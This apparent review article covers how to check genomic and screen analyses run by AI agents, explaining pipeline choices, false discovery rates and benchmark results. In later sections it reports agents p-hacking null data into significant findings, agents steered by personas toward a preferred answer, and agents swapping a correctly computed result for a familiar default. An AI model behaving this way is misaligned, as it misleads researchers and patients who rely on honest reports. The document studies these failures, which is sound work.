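# Checking genomic and screen analyses run by AI agents: who verifies the results and how to design the validation

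## What an analysis agent does and what there is to check

Genomics is the study of all of an organism's DNA and what the genes in it do. Much of the work is computing. A sequencing machine or a laboratory screen produces files too large for anyone to read, so a chain of programs (a pipeline) turns them into something a biologist can use, such as a short list of genes that may explain a disease. Researchers have started to give this work to AI agents, and someone then has to decide whether to believe the results. An agent here is a language model that plans an analysis, runs tools and code on the data, reads the output and decides the next step.

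### One family, step by step

*Agentic genomics* (Corpas, Guio and Fatumo, 2026) follows an agent through a search for disease-causing variants in a child and two parents. The example is an illustration, with no timings or error counts. The agent starts with three exomes. An exome is the part of the genome that codes for proteins, about 50 million of its 3.2 billion letters. The researcher asks in a few plain sentences for two patterns. One is the *de novo* variant, which the child has but neither parent does. The other is the compound heterozygous pair, in which the child has inherited a different altered copy of the same gene from each parent.

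Sequencing machines read a genome as millions of short fragments, called reads, and give every letter a quality score. The agent picks a program, fastp, to check quality and cut away the artificial sequence that the laboratory attached to each fragment. Even at this early step, the agent has to decide how strictly to trim.

The next step is alignment, in which a program finds where each read belongs on a reference genome. The agent chooses the program, BWA-MEM2, and the version of the reference, GRCh38. An older version, GRCh37, numbers the same positions differently, so a later tool set up for GRCh37 will look in the wrong places. In the example, the alignment program rejects its index, a lookup file it needs. The agent works out why, rebuilds the file and continues without asking anyone.

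Variant calling is the statistical step, in which a program uses the reads covering each position to infer which DNA letters the person carries there. The agent decides to run two callers, GATK HaplotypeCaller and DeepVariant, so that each can be checked against the other. It must also decide what to do where they disagree, and the example includes no rule for that.

The choice of variant caller can change the results substantially. Koboldt (2020), in *Best practices for variant calling in clinical sequencing*, puts the usual agreement between good callers at 80–90% or higher, which can still leave thousands of differences across a genome. Agreement can be far worse for *de novo* variants. Liang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Analysis for the Performance of Variant Calling Pipelines*, ran three common tools on the exomes of one family and got 2,570, 189 and 374 candidates. After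 a filter on read counts, the three lists shared 22 candidates. Liang and colleagues cite a mutation rate of one to three per 100 million positions per generation. A child's exome has two copies of about 50 million positions, so it should hold roughly one to three new mutations. By this estimate, nearly all the candidates were errors, and even 22 seems too many.

So the agent has to filter the variants, and every threshold is a choice. *De novo variants in congenital diaphragmatic hernia*, a study of children with a birth defect of the diaphragm, kept a variant only if at least five of the child's reads carried it and those made up at least 20% of the reads at that position. Each parent had to have at least ten reads without the variant, and fewer than 5% of the parent's reads could carry it. The study also dropped any variant with a frequency above 0.1% in a population database. The parental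 thresholds matter as much as the child's because, with too few reads from the mother, a variant that she passed on can look new.

The last steps are annotation and ranking. The agent looks up what each remaining variant does to its gene and whether public databases such as ClinVar link it to a disease. It chooses the databases, decides how to weigh the evidence, and gives a human reviewer a ranked list.

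The example omits two steps that Koboldt recommends. One is marking duplicates, the redundant copies of a single DNA molecule that make up 5–15% of the reads in a typical exome. The other is confirming from the data that the three samples come from a child and its parents. The omission may mean nothing in a sketch, but in a real run, a reviewer who saw only the ranked list could not tell whether the steps had been done. Corpas and colleagues see a similar trade-off. The agent recovers from errors and runs the second variant caller that a hurried analyst might skip, but it may pass over a borderline quality figure that an experienced analyst would investigate.

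### Other analyses that agents run

RNA sequencing (RNA-seq) measures gene expression, or how active each gene is. Cells copy active genes into RNA. The laboratory sequences this RNA, and software counts the reads from each gene. Analysts then compare the counts between groups, such as diseased and healthy tissue. Newer methods count the reads for each cell separately.

A genome-wide association study compares the DNA of many people, often hundreds of thousands, at millions of positions to find variants that are more common in those with a given disease or trait. Such a variant marks a region of the genome but may not be the cause, because people inherit neighbouring variants together.

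In a CRISPR screen, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disrupt many genes, typically one or a few in each cell, and measure the effect of each disruption. A gene whose disruption has an effect is called a hit. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* describes a screen in which scientists disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes and collected results from about 7.7 million mouse-brain cells. Nearly 2,000 agents analyzed the results in 32 minutes. In *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, OpenAI calls the output research leads, and the proposed explanations still need laboratory tests.

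### Chance findings

All of these methods test thousands of genes or variants at once, which changes what a "significant" result means. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers often call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With thousands of tests, many p-values will fall below 0.05 by chance alone. *Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions* explains that the expected number of false hits is the number of tests without a real effect times the threshold. If none of 20,000 tested genes has a real effect, about 1,000 will still be significant at 5%, and a million such variants would give about 50,000 false hits.

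The false discovery rate is more useful because it is the expected share of false findings among those on the list. *MultipleTesting.com*, a paper on a correction tool for life scientists, explains that an error rate of 5% means 5% of the genes without an effect get onto the list, while a false discovery rate of 5% means about five in every 100 genes on the list have no effect.

The share of false hits in a list can be much higher than the p-value threshold. Suppose 500 of 20,000 genes have a real effect and the experiment detects 400 of them. At an uncorrected 5% threshold, the other 19,500 genes add about 975 false hits, so about 70% of the list is wrong. The usual remedy, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the p-values and sets a stricter limit for shorter lists. At the 5% level, for a list of 100 hits out of 20,000 genes, the hundredth p-value can be no higher than 0.00025. The procedure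 corrects only for the tests entered into it, so if an agent tries a dozen versions of an analysis and reports one, the correction doesn't account for the other eleven.

### Agent, pipeline and chatbot

Laboratories automated these chains of programs long before language models. Workflow managers such as Nextflow, Snakemake and Galaxy run a sequence that a person has set in advance. A fixed pipeline that meets the broken index file stops or follows a branch that someone wrote for that case. An agent writes a script, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do about it, whereas a chatbot writes the script and leaves the other steps to a person.

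Corpas and colleagues call the practice "agentic genomics" and set four necessary conditions for it. The agent makes decisions while the analysis runs. It uses a library of validated operations, or "skills", rather than improvising code. It evaluates intermediate results and adjusts the analysis in response. The researcher directs it in ordinary language.

The second condition is open to dispute. It would exclude agents that write their own code, yet the same article surveys AutoBA, which generates and runs code. Corpas also created and maintains ClawBio, one such skill library. *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test, under which a system is agentic if it can determine or revise at least part of the route from research objective to output. The looser test is better for anyone who has to check results, because improvised code needs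 more checking.

A laboratory can test a fixed pipeline once and then rely on it for similar data. An agent may choose different steps next time, so the check has to cover those steps as well as the tools. Ang and colleagues separate technical repairs, such as a corrected file path or a missing software package, from changes that can alter the meaning of a result, such as a new filter threshold, statistical model or reference genome. Rebuilding the index was a repair. Switching to GRCh37 because a working index was available would have been a scientific decision, even though the log might have shown an equally smooth recovery.

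### Three questions inside "is it right?"

Checking an agent's analysis can mean checking whether the steps ran correctly on the right data, whether the method suits the data, or whether the finding is biologically true. Passing one of these checks is only weak evidence that the analysis would pass the others.

Ang and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that looks for immune cells in a state specific to a disease. Every command succeeds, and the analysis would pass software tests. The plots look plausible, and an inflammation pathway stands out. But the laboratory sequenced all the patient samples in one batch and all the healthy donor samples in another, so no analysis of these data can separate the effects of the disease from those of the batch. The agent also treats each cell as an independent observation, although thousands of cells come from the same few donors, which makes the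 results look far more certain than they are.

The article divides the checking into five gates: execution, design, inference, biological and external. They fit the three questions roughly as follows.

| Question | Gates | What can answer it | In the family exome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the steps run correctly on the right data? | Execution | Software tests | Are the files complete, and do the samples match the family? |
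| Does the method suit the data and the question? | Design, inference | An analyst who knows the method and the study; a statistician for the harder cases | Are ten reads enough to say that a parent lacks the variant? |
| Is the finding true of biology? | Biological, external | Independent data, bench experiments | Do unrelated patients have damaging variants in the same gene? Does the variant disable the protein in cells? |

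The third question often contains several claims that need different evidence. A second sequencing method can settle whether the child carries the variant, but resequencing the child can't show that the variant causes the disease. Data from independent patients help establish the cause, unless they share the original data's biases. An experiment in cells can show that the variant damages the protein, but not that the damage made this child ill.

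The word "validation" does not distinguish among these three questions. Corpas and colleagues use it only for technical and methodological checks, which address the first two, and leave the third to peer review, outside experiments and replication. An agent that is "validated" in their sense may never have had a finding tested in a laboratory.

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) explains why programmers can rely on tests much more than analysts of a fixed dataset can. When a coding agent writes a faulty program, the tests fail and the program is discarded, so each round leaves fewer candidates. An agent that reanalyses a fixed dataset gets no such correction. Each new choice of model or filter can add another plausible explanation, and only new measurements can rule explanations out.

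To show how easily this happens, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and each reported the result it was told to find. For each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the first agent estimated that scores on a depression questionnaire were 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.068 to 0.023 lower). The second estimated that they were 0.005 points higher (0.050 lower to 0.060 higher). The second interval includes both zero and the first agent's estimate, so the second analysis was too imprecise to distinguish that effect from no effect. The results therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. Both analyses ran correctly, so noticing this requires the second kind of check, in which someone compares the intervals.

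### From producing analyses to checking them

Corpas and colleagues argue that agents move the bottleneck in computational biology from building pipelines to validating their output. A trained person used to need hours to set up an exome analysis, and an agent needs minutes. The time an expert needs to judge the result has not fallen as much, and the expertise still takes years to acquire. Some errors don't stop the run and produce a plausible result, so a finished run is weak evidence of a correct one. They want the amount of checking to rise with the stakes. They describe their comparison of human and agent workflows as a qualitative synthesis without measured values, so for genomics the thesis rests on argument and early experience.

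Evidence from other fields supports this. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, set groups of agents to work on optimisation theory and physical science. Within weeks they had more notes, drafts and proofs than they could review, and they estimate that a full review would take months. They had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked. Results in their fields are also easier to check than biomedical results, since a computer can verify a formal proof step by step. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that checking a candidate solution in mathematics takes almost no resources, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

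An agent's analyses have to wait both for people to read and question them and for laboratory time. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), from Google DeepMind, which develops research agents, is mostly about the wait for laboratory time. It argues that ideas become easier to produce while cell lines still need time to grow. A survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech fits that account. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have drawn in too many heavy users of AI.

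In the same survey, Hall reports that 46% of respondents whose work AI speeds up lose more than a quarter of the time saved to checking its output, so a majority lose a quarter or less. Either adequate checking still takes most of them fairly little time, or they are not checking enough. We can't tell which from the survey, because its questions covered how long people spend checking, not how many errors they miss.

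## How often agents reach the right answer in tests

Agents' accuracy varies widely between tests, all of which cover work a laboratory might give them. In November 2026, the best model got 81% of the questions right on a set of puzzles about biological samples. A leading model got 38% on long statistical problems in genetics in September. When agents repeated whole published studies in August, the best of them reproduced just under half of the results.

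Such a test, or benchmark, consists of tasks with data files and an answer key. The agent works in a sealed computing environment with the usual software, normally with little or no internet access so that it can't look up the answer. It submits a number, a list of genes or a table, and a program or another language model compares this with the key. Writing the key is the hard part. Test makers have taken answers from a scientist's own analysis, from a fact about the sample established by other means, and from simulated data whose true values they know.

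### Answers from a scientist's analysis

BixBench is based on 53 analyses by working bioinformaticians, each with a hypothesis, data and code (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing BixBench*). A language model drafted questions from the analyses, and the analysts approved, edited or rejected them, leaving 296. The correct answer to each question is the analyst's own finding.

In early tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 17% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o 9%. When given multiple-choice options and no way to decline, both models did only slightly better than chance. Phylo's *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (2026) puts the accuracy in the original paper at about 21%. By February 2026, Phylo's agent, Biomni Lab, had reached 52.2%, and three competitors had scored between 38.5% and 42.4%.

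Phylo then looked at why agents still failed and found that some failures came from flaws in the test. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that did not specify whether "benign" variants included "likely benign" ones. Some reference answers were also wrong. Some analysts had run DESeq2, a program that expects raw read counts, on already normalised data. Others had removed samples without giving a rule, or had used a different file from the one in the question.

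With several domain experts, Phylo removed or revised faulty questions and published a set of 50, BixBench-Verified-50, with a record of every change. The same agents did much better on it:

| Agent | Full BixBench | BixBench-Verified-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab | 52.2% | 88.7% |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 39.5% | 65.3% |
| OpenAI Agents SDK (GPT-5.2) | 38.5% | 61.3% |

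The published corrections leave little doubt that the original key had errors, but the table doesn't show how much those errors lowered the agents' scores. The 50 questions are a selection, so they may also be easier than the rest. Phylo chose them after studying where agents failed, and it sells the agent that came first. Scoring the same 50 questions with both the old and new keys would have isolated the effect of the corrections.

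The highest BixBench score in a June 2026 listing by LLM Stats is 80.5%, which OpenAI reported for its own GPT-5.5. This score is hard to compare with Phylo's figures. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes three ways to run the test: free answers graded by a language model, multiple choice with an "insufficient information" option, and multiple choice without it. Time limits can also affect scores, as mirrorphysics points out in *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence*. A BixBench score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the version, format and limits used. The corrected set may also leave little room for improvement, since Zhang reports near-perfect results for agents with added skills in *Skill-Augmented Frontier Agents Nearly Saturate BixBench-Verified-50*.

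*BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) is much harder. It gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, averaging 67 GB per study, and instructions naming the tools, settings and filters to use. The agents had to produce 138 outputs, such as tables of read counts or lists of genes that differ between groups. A program scored each output's agreement with the published one on one or more measures and multiplied the scores. The product had to be at least 0.80 to pass, so three scores had to average about 0.93 or higher.

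Experts helped to set that threshold by rating 25 outputs. Those that kept the original biological meaning scored 0.80 on average, and Koch and colleagues made that the pass mark. Because 0.80 is an average, some acceptable outputs must fall below it, so the test probably fails some work that a biologist could use.

GPT-5.6 Sol did best, with 48% of its outputs passing, and three other models came within two points of it. Each model tried each task only once, so gaps that small don't show which model is better. Claude Opus 5 got 41%, partly because it formatted some files wrongly on three tasks, which is an annoyance in a laboratory but not a scientific error.

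Large datasets were a more serious problem. The 13 models averaged 0.37 on tasks with less than 50 GB of raw data and 0.10 on those with more than 100 GB. Scores were also low (0.24) for outputs at least three steps away from the raw data. Koch and colleagues suggest that early errors accumulate, but that can't be the whole explanation, because outputs made directly from the raw data, with no earlier errors to inherit, scored lower (0.30) than those one step further on (0.44).

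*OmicsBench* (Shaked and Nagisetty, 2026) also took its answers from published papers, but gave agents the work one step at a time, as a scientist might. Its 97 tasks contain 662 steps. Of the 12 models, Opus 5 had the best average score, 0.57 out of 1. Scores include partial credit, so this does not mean that 57% of its steps were correct. When multiple-choice steps were excluded, agents scored at least 0.7 on only 15 to 24% of steps at the first attempt. Even when told an answer was wrong and given up to two more tries, they reached that score on only 22 to 34%. Every model did worse on steps that depended on its earlier answers.

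Agents most often failed by submitting far too many or too few results, for instance because they used their own statistical filter instead of the specified one. Some agents wrote whole answers from memory.

An answer key based on published work shows whether an agent can reproduce what a scientist did. When the two disagree, either may be wrong, or both may have made defensible choices. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that their test includes errors from its source papers. They prescribed the methods because an agent that chose a valid alternative could otherwise fail, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent can choose a method.

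### Answers known from the sample

For BioMysteryBench, Anthropic asked experts to write questions about facts that don't depend on anyone's analysis. In one example from *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), a laboratory test has identified the virus infecting a patient, and the agent has to name it from the patient's RNA sequences. Other questions ask which gene researchers disabled in a set of samples, or which two samples come from the parents of a third. Only the final answer counts, so the agent can use any method. Question writers also had to show that the data contain the signal.

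Up to five experts tried each of the 99 questions. Anthropic calls 76 of the questions human-solvable because at least one expert solved each of them, and the other 23 human-difficult because no expert did. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 77.4% on the human-solvable set and 23.5% on the human-difficult set. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.1% and 49.4%, as Anthropic reported when it released the model. These figures don't compare the models with an average expert, because a question counts as human-solvable even if only one expert got it right.

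This answer key also needed correction. After outside feedback, Anthropic removed three human-solvable problems and six human-difficult ones. Those six were about a quarter of the problems the experts had failed to solve, so some of the experts' failures may have been due to flawed problems.

The best recent figures from outside Anthropic are in Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), updated on November 5. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first at 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol at 79.6%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 79.3%. Each score is the mean of three runs through the whole test. With 90 questions remaining in the test, the gap between first and second place is four answers out of 270.

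CompBioBench, from the drug companies Genentech and Roche, has a similar design. Its 100 tasks use synthetic data or real datasets with hidden or scrambled labels, so that each has a single correct answer. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 81% overall and 69% on the hardest questions. Models took an average of 11 to 18 minutes per task, according to Koch and colleagues, compared with 6.8 hours in BixBench3.

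These tests avoid the disputes over method that affect BixBench, but they cover only questions whose answers are checkable facts. Researchers usually ask less definite questions, such as why a drug works in some patients. A right answer also doesn't show that the analysis was sound. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised a pattern or drew on its knowledge of the literature where the experts had used algorithms and databases. This approach may be valid, but it could fail on a gene or organism that few papers describe.

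### Simulated data

OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) uses only simulated data. Li and Ho argue that a long analysis of real data has too many defensible paths for one answer key. Suppose an analysis has six steps, and at each step a flawless analyst has a 10% chance of making a reasonable choice that leads to a different answer from the key's. The analyst would match the key only 53% of the time (0.9 to the power of six). Much of the test's apparent difficulty would therefore come from using a single answer key.

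In a simulation, the test makers decide what is true and then build complications around it. One problem concerns a fictional recessive disease, which a child can have only if both parents carry a faulty gene. One partner has tested negative, and the agent must estimate the remaining risk for a pregnancy from five tables, with no instructions on method. Some apparent deletions in the gene are really signals from similar DNA elsewhere. The screening test misses more carriers in one ancestry group than in another, so an average over everyone hides the difference. Only some potential partners have test results, and they are not typical of the rest. The right answer is 0.00277, or about one in 360.

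Li and Ho check each problem by making plausible mistakes on purpose, such as using the average sensitivity or looking only at tested partners. These mistakes must produce an answer clearly outside the accepted range, because otherwise a wrong analysis could pass by luck. They also require the answer to stay within the range when a quality threshold changes by a small, reasonable amount, since a sound analysis could otherwise fail.

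Even here, outside reviewers found errors in the answer key. In one problem, the reference solution was described as using a standard method for estimating genetic correlation but did something else. In another, a reviewer noticed that the simulated correlation between children and their parents was too low and traced it to a faulty formula. OpenAI corrected these problems and withdrew two others. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the final 129 problems, so the other 47 have had less scrutiny.

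GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of GeneBench-Pro problems in June 2026, up from 4.9% for GPT-5.2. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. OpenAI predicted in *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) that models might saturate the test by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra had reached 37.8% by September, according to Vellum, a software company.

Agents can score low even when they make most choices correctly. Each problem has between three and 13 points at which a plausible wrong choice changes the answer, with a median of six. An agent that made six independent choices and got each one right 81% of the time would reach the right answer 28% of the time. Li and Ho saw a similar pattern when they read the models' reasoning. The agents often noticed a problem in the data and fixed it locally, but then carried on with a statistical method that the problem had made unsuitable.

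Simulated problems are unrealistic in that they can all be solved. Real data may be too poor or too confounded to answer the question, and then the right response is to stop. Many real datasets are also larger than the simulated ones and have missing documentation.

### Single-cell and spatial data

Tests on single-cell and spatial data show how much the length of a task matters. Spatial data also record where in a tissue each gene is active. LatchBio, which makes software for biological data, has written tests of both short and long analyses.

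Anthropic reported in July that Claude Opus 5 scored 72.5% for spatial data and 60.6% for single-cell data on short problems, such as labelling cell types or correcting differences between batches. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that the best agents' agreement with reference results was only around 0.4 on a scale up to 1, but it tested models that are now old and scored them differently.

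Agents scored lower on the long version. In LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology*, they had to get from raw data to a biological conclusion without a prescribed method. The best agent passed eight of 72 attempts, or 11.1%, in May 2026. LatchBio tested models older than Opus 5, so not all of the difference comes from task length. It also found that some published claims did not reproduce cleanly, and had people repeat the analyses before using the results as answers.

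*EpiBench* (2026), another LatchBio test, covers the chemical marks and proteins on DNA that affect gene activity. Agents filled in 68.2% of the individual answer fields correctly but got the whole answer right in 31.0% of attempts. In seven of the evaluations that the researchers reviewed by hand, GPT-5.5 computed the correct result but didn't submit it. In four of these, the right answer appeared in its output before it substituted a more familiar default or biological expectation. Comparing the final report with the intermediate files can help reviewers catch such errors.

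### Repeat runs

An agent can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so it matters whether it can repeat a success. Each model attempted every BioMysteryBench question five times. Of the human-solvable problems that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% at least four times and 9% only once or twice. Of the human-difficult problems it solved at least once, it solved 44% at least four times and another 44% only once or twice. Sonnet 4.6's share of problems solved at least four times fell further, from 75% on the human-solvable set to 22% on the human-difficult set.

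Claude Mythos Preview did this analysis, and Anthropic's staff thought it held up. However, the percentages for human-difficult problems are based on very few problems. They are consistent with a total of nine, of which Opus 4.6 solved four reliably, four rarely and one three times. One more or one fewer problem in a category would change its share by 11 percentage points.

The model's commentary also describes nearly half of the wins on hard problems as lucky. That is true if we count problems, but not if we count correct runs. Opus 4.6 averaged 23.5% on the 23 hard problems with five attempts at each, which comes to 27 correct runs. The four problems it rarely solved can account for only four to eight of those runs, or 15 to 30%.

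A success in a demonstration is even weaker evidence, because someone may have picked it from several attempts. An agent that succeeds one time in five has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts. If a company shows only a successful run, the agent will look reliable. Even if nobody selected the run, one correct result isn't enough to tell whether the agent is always right or happened to be right this time.

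Running the agent again helps, but agreement between runs doesn't prove that the answer is right. On human-solvable problems, the Claude models mostly succeeded every time or failed every time. Shaked and Nagisetty found little variation between three runs of the same task, though the scores were mediocre and each was an average over several steps, which reduces variation. Rodriques and colleagues tried a majority vote over ten runs on multiple-choice questions and saw no improvement. Their models are old, but a majority vote still can't correct a mistake that an agent makes every time.

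In *BIABench* (2026), a test on biological images, the longest of three runs was the best in only 20 of the 70 cases where the runs disagreed, slightly worse than picking at random. A language model that judged the quality of the agents' work was little help either, since it gave almost every run at least 0.5 out of 1.

### Who wrote the tests

Companies that sell models or agents wrote several of the most prominent tests.

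| Test | Maker | How the maker's own product did |
|---|---|---|
| BixBench | FutureHouse, which builds research agents, with ScienceMachine | FutureHouse ran other companies' models in its own agent |
| BixBench-Verified-50 | Phylo | First |
| BixBench3 | Edison Scientific, which develops research agents | Edison tested only other companies' models |
| BioMysteryBench | Anthropic | First in Vals AI's November results |
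| GeneBench-Pro | OpenAI | First |
| CompBioBench | Genentech and Roche | No model of theirs among the reported scores |
| OmicsBench | University of Michigan and AfterQuery, a data company | No model of theirs in the test |

A vendor's test can favor its own product even without cheating, because the vendor decides which tasks matter and has seen how its agent fails. The bias can also work against the vendor. OpenAI used its own models to find and harden difficult problems, and suspected that this would put those models at a disadvantage. Outside testing is the best remedy. BioMysteryBench has had some, and OpenAI has given 50 GeneBench-Pro problems to the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

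### From a pass rate to a new analysis

An agent's pass rate on a test is an average over the problems, and its success rate on most of them can be far from that average. An agent that passes 80% of a test may therefore have much more or less than a 20% chance of getting its next analysis wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass rate on GeneBench-Pro was 28.7%, but it never solved 46% of the problems in up to ten attempts, and it solved 30% of them at least half the time. A user with a new problem doesn't know which group it belongs to.

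The average score also depends on the mix of easier and harder problems. Opus 5's two scores on BioMysteryBench combine to about 82% because the test has 73 human-solvable problems and 17 human-difficult ones. A laboratory whose questions were split evenly between the two kinds could expect about 70%. The part of a test that most resembles the laboratory's work is a better starting point than the overall score. For someone with 120 GB of raw data, the 0.10 that models averaged on the largest BixBench3 tasks is more relevant than the best model's overall score, although the best model will probably beat that average.

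Test scores also vary by chance. A score of 80% on 90 questions has a margin of error of roughly eight percentage points either way, if we treat the questions as a sample of all similar ones. This margin doesn't account for new kinds of experiments or datasets that can't answer the question.

A failed test item may reflect an error in the answer key, a formatting mistake or a refusal, which Vals AI counts as a failure, rather than an analytical error. The model that earned a score also may not be the one that analyses the data. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when safety filters flagged a prompt to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead. The switch appeared only in a separate log. For general users of the later Fable 5.1, flagged life-science queries go to Opus 5, according to R&D World.

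Pass rates are still useful for choosing between agents and deciding how much checking to plan. Users should expect to redo much of the work if agents fail most similar tasks. If agents pass most of them, the pass rate is a reasonable first estimate of how likely the result is to be right, and users should adjust it based on evidence from the actual run. The agent's tone is poor evidence. Vals AI found that when models got a BioMysteryBench question wrong, they overwhelmingly gave the wrong answer with confidence.

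## Setting the standard of proof before the agent starts

The amount of error a laboratory can accept depends on how it will use the result. If it uses an agent's list of 20 candidate genes only to choose its next experiments, four false leads waste four experiments. The same error rate in a published list of disease genes would mislead other groups, and in a diagnostic report it could harm patients. The people who will use the result should agree on its purpose and the evidence required before the agent opens the data. Once they have seen an attractive result, they may be tempted to decide that the evidence for it is enough.

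### Three tiers of use

Corpas and colleagues propose three tiers of validation:

| Tier | Use | What the tool needs | Errors it may make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Exploring hypotheses | Automatic tests of its code, including empty and malformed files; minimal logging; a researcher who reviews every output | False positives, if the researcher catches them during interpretation |
| Benchmarked | Publishing an analysis or comparing methods | All of the above, plus accuracy figures with confidence intervals on public reference data, independent benchmarking and a list of known failures | Known failures, if the developers document them |
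| Clinical | Diagnosis, patient care, drug choice | All of the above, plus tests at several independent sites, locked software versions, a full audit trail and regulatory review | Almost no missed findings in diagnosis |

They then graded four agent systems using only published evidence and placed all four in the research tier. CellAtria, from the drug company AstraZeneca, and Bio-Copilot were approaching the benchmarked tier, but CellAtria had no published accuracy figures with confidence intervals on public reference data, and Bio-Copilot's benchmarks were internal. The other two were AutoBA, which had sometimes left out steps or picked unsuitable tools, and Corpas's own ClawBio, which he and his co-authors did not rate above the others.

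The tiers rate tools, and a well-tested tool can still produce a false finding if someone runs it in many ways and reports the best result. None of the three tiers requires a written analysis plan or a count of the tests run, although the same article recommends both. A laboratory that wants to publish a finding has to add the plan and the count itself.

### Why cheap analysis produces more false positives

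Corpas and colleagues warn that a researcher can now tell an agent to run a dozen versions of an analysis, each with a slightly different filter, adjustment or group of patients, and report the most striking result. If there is no real effect and the twelve tests are independent, each has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing, so the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%.

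Versions of one analysis are not independent, because they use mostly the same data. If all twelve always gave the same answer, the chance of a false hit would stay at 5%. For normally distributed test statistics, the chance is about 13% if every pair has a correlation of 0.9, and 32% if every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Twelve small changes to a filter therefore raise the chance of a false hit less than twelve different patient groups or outcomes do.

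Human analysts can search in this way too, and even those who don't search disagree with one another. In a 2018 study, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. Agents have made the search cheaper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent tried 100 versions of an analysis in around 15 minutes for about $1.68.

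### What agents do with this freedom

Agents differ from run to run even when nobody steers them. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that language models produced different results from the same instructions, data and settings. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had 150 agents test the same six hypotheses on ten years of stock-market data, and the agents differed substantially in what they chose to measure.

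This scatter turns into bias when someone prefers one answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets, including the one on referees. They fixed the hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, but varied the agents' instructions. These ranged from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed between these extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

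An AI auditor then read the full record of every run. It rejected 57% of the runs whose instructions most strongly encouraged p-hacking and 23% of those with neutral instructions. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

Miao and colleagues found that a stated belief could be enough to shift an agent's results. One of their four questions was whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. Some agents had a short description of themselves as believers in the effect and others as sceptics, but all were told to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds and chose one of the 100 for its report. Believers and sceptics got nearly the same results in the first round. The gap grew as they explored, and grew further when they chose what to report, so the believers reported larger effects. Across the four questions,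 86% of the reports passed an AI review, and at least two of three human reviewers accepted 31 of a sample of 40.

Newer models seem harder to steer this way. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the experiment on one of the four questions, whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that Miao and colleagues had used, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result that matched its pro- or anti-immigration persona. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) also found that a stated belief changed the agents' methods but not their overall estimates.

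An ordinary request for an interesting result did much more harm. Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect, each with 2,000 participants and nine outcomes measured twice. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the next study, and told them to explain their choice and discuss how exploratory it was. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. If the 18 measurements were independent, testing each one once would give at least one false positive in at most about 60% of trials, so the two GPT models must have searched well beyond that, for example through subgroups and alternative statistical models.

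Most of this evidence comes from social science, and the gut bacteria example is the closest to genomics. But genomic analyses also leave plenty of room for choice, as shown when three variant callers gave different results for one family's exomes. A laboratory that asks an agent for a striking result should assume that the agent will find one.

### A written question and a primary outcome

The easiest safeguard is a one-page plan written before the run. It should state the question, the samples, and the primary outcome, which is the single result that will decide the answer. Any other finding is a lead for later work. For the family exome, the primary outcome could be the list of *de novo* variants that pass stated limits on read counts and population frequency. The plan would also include a rule for cases where the two variant callers disagree.

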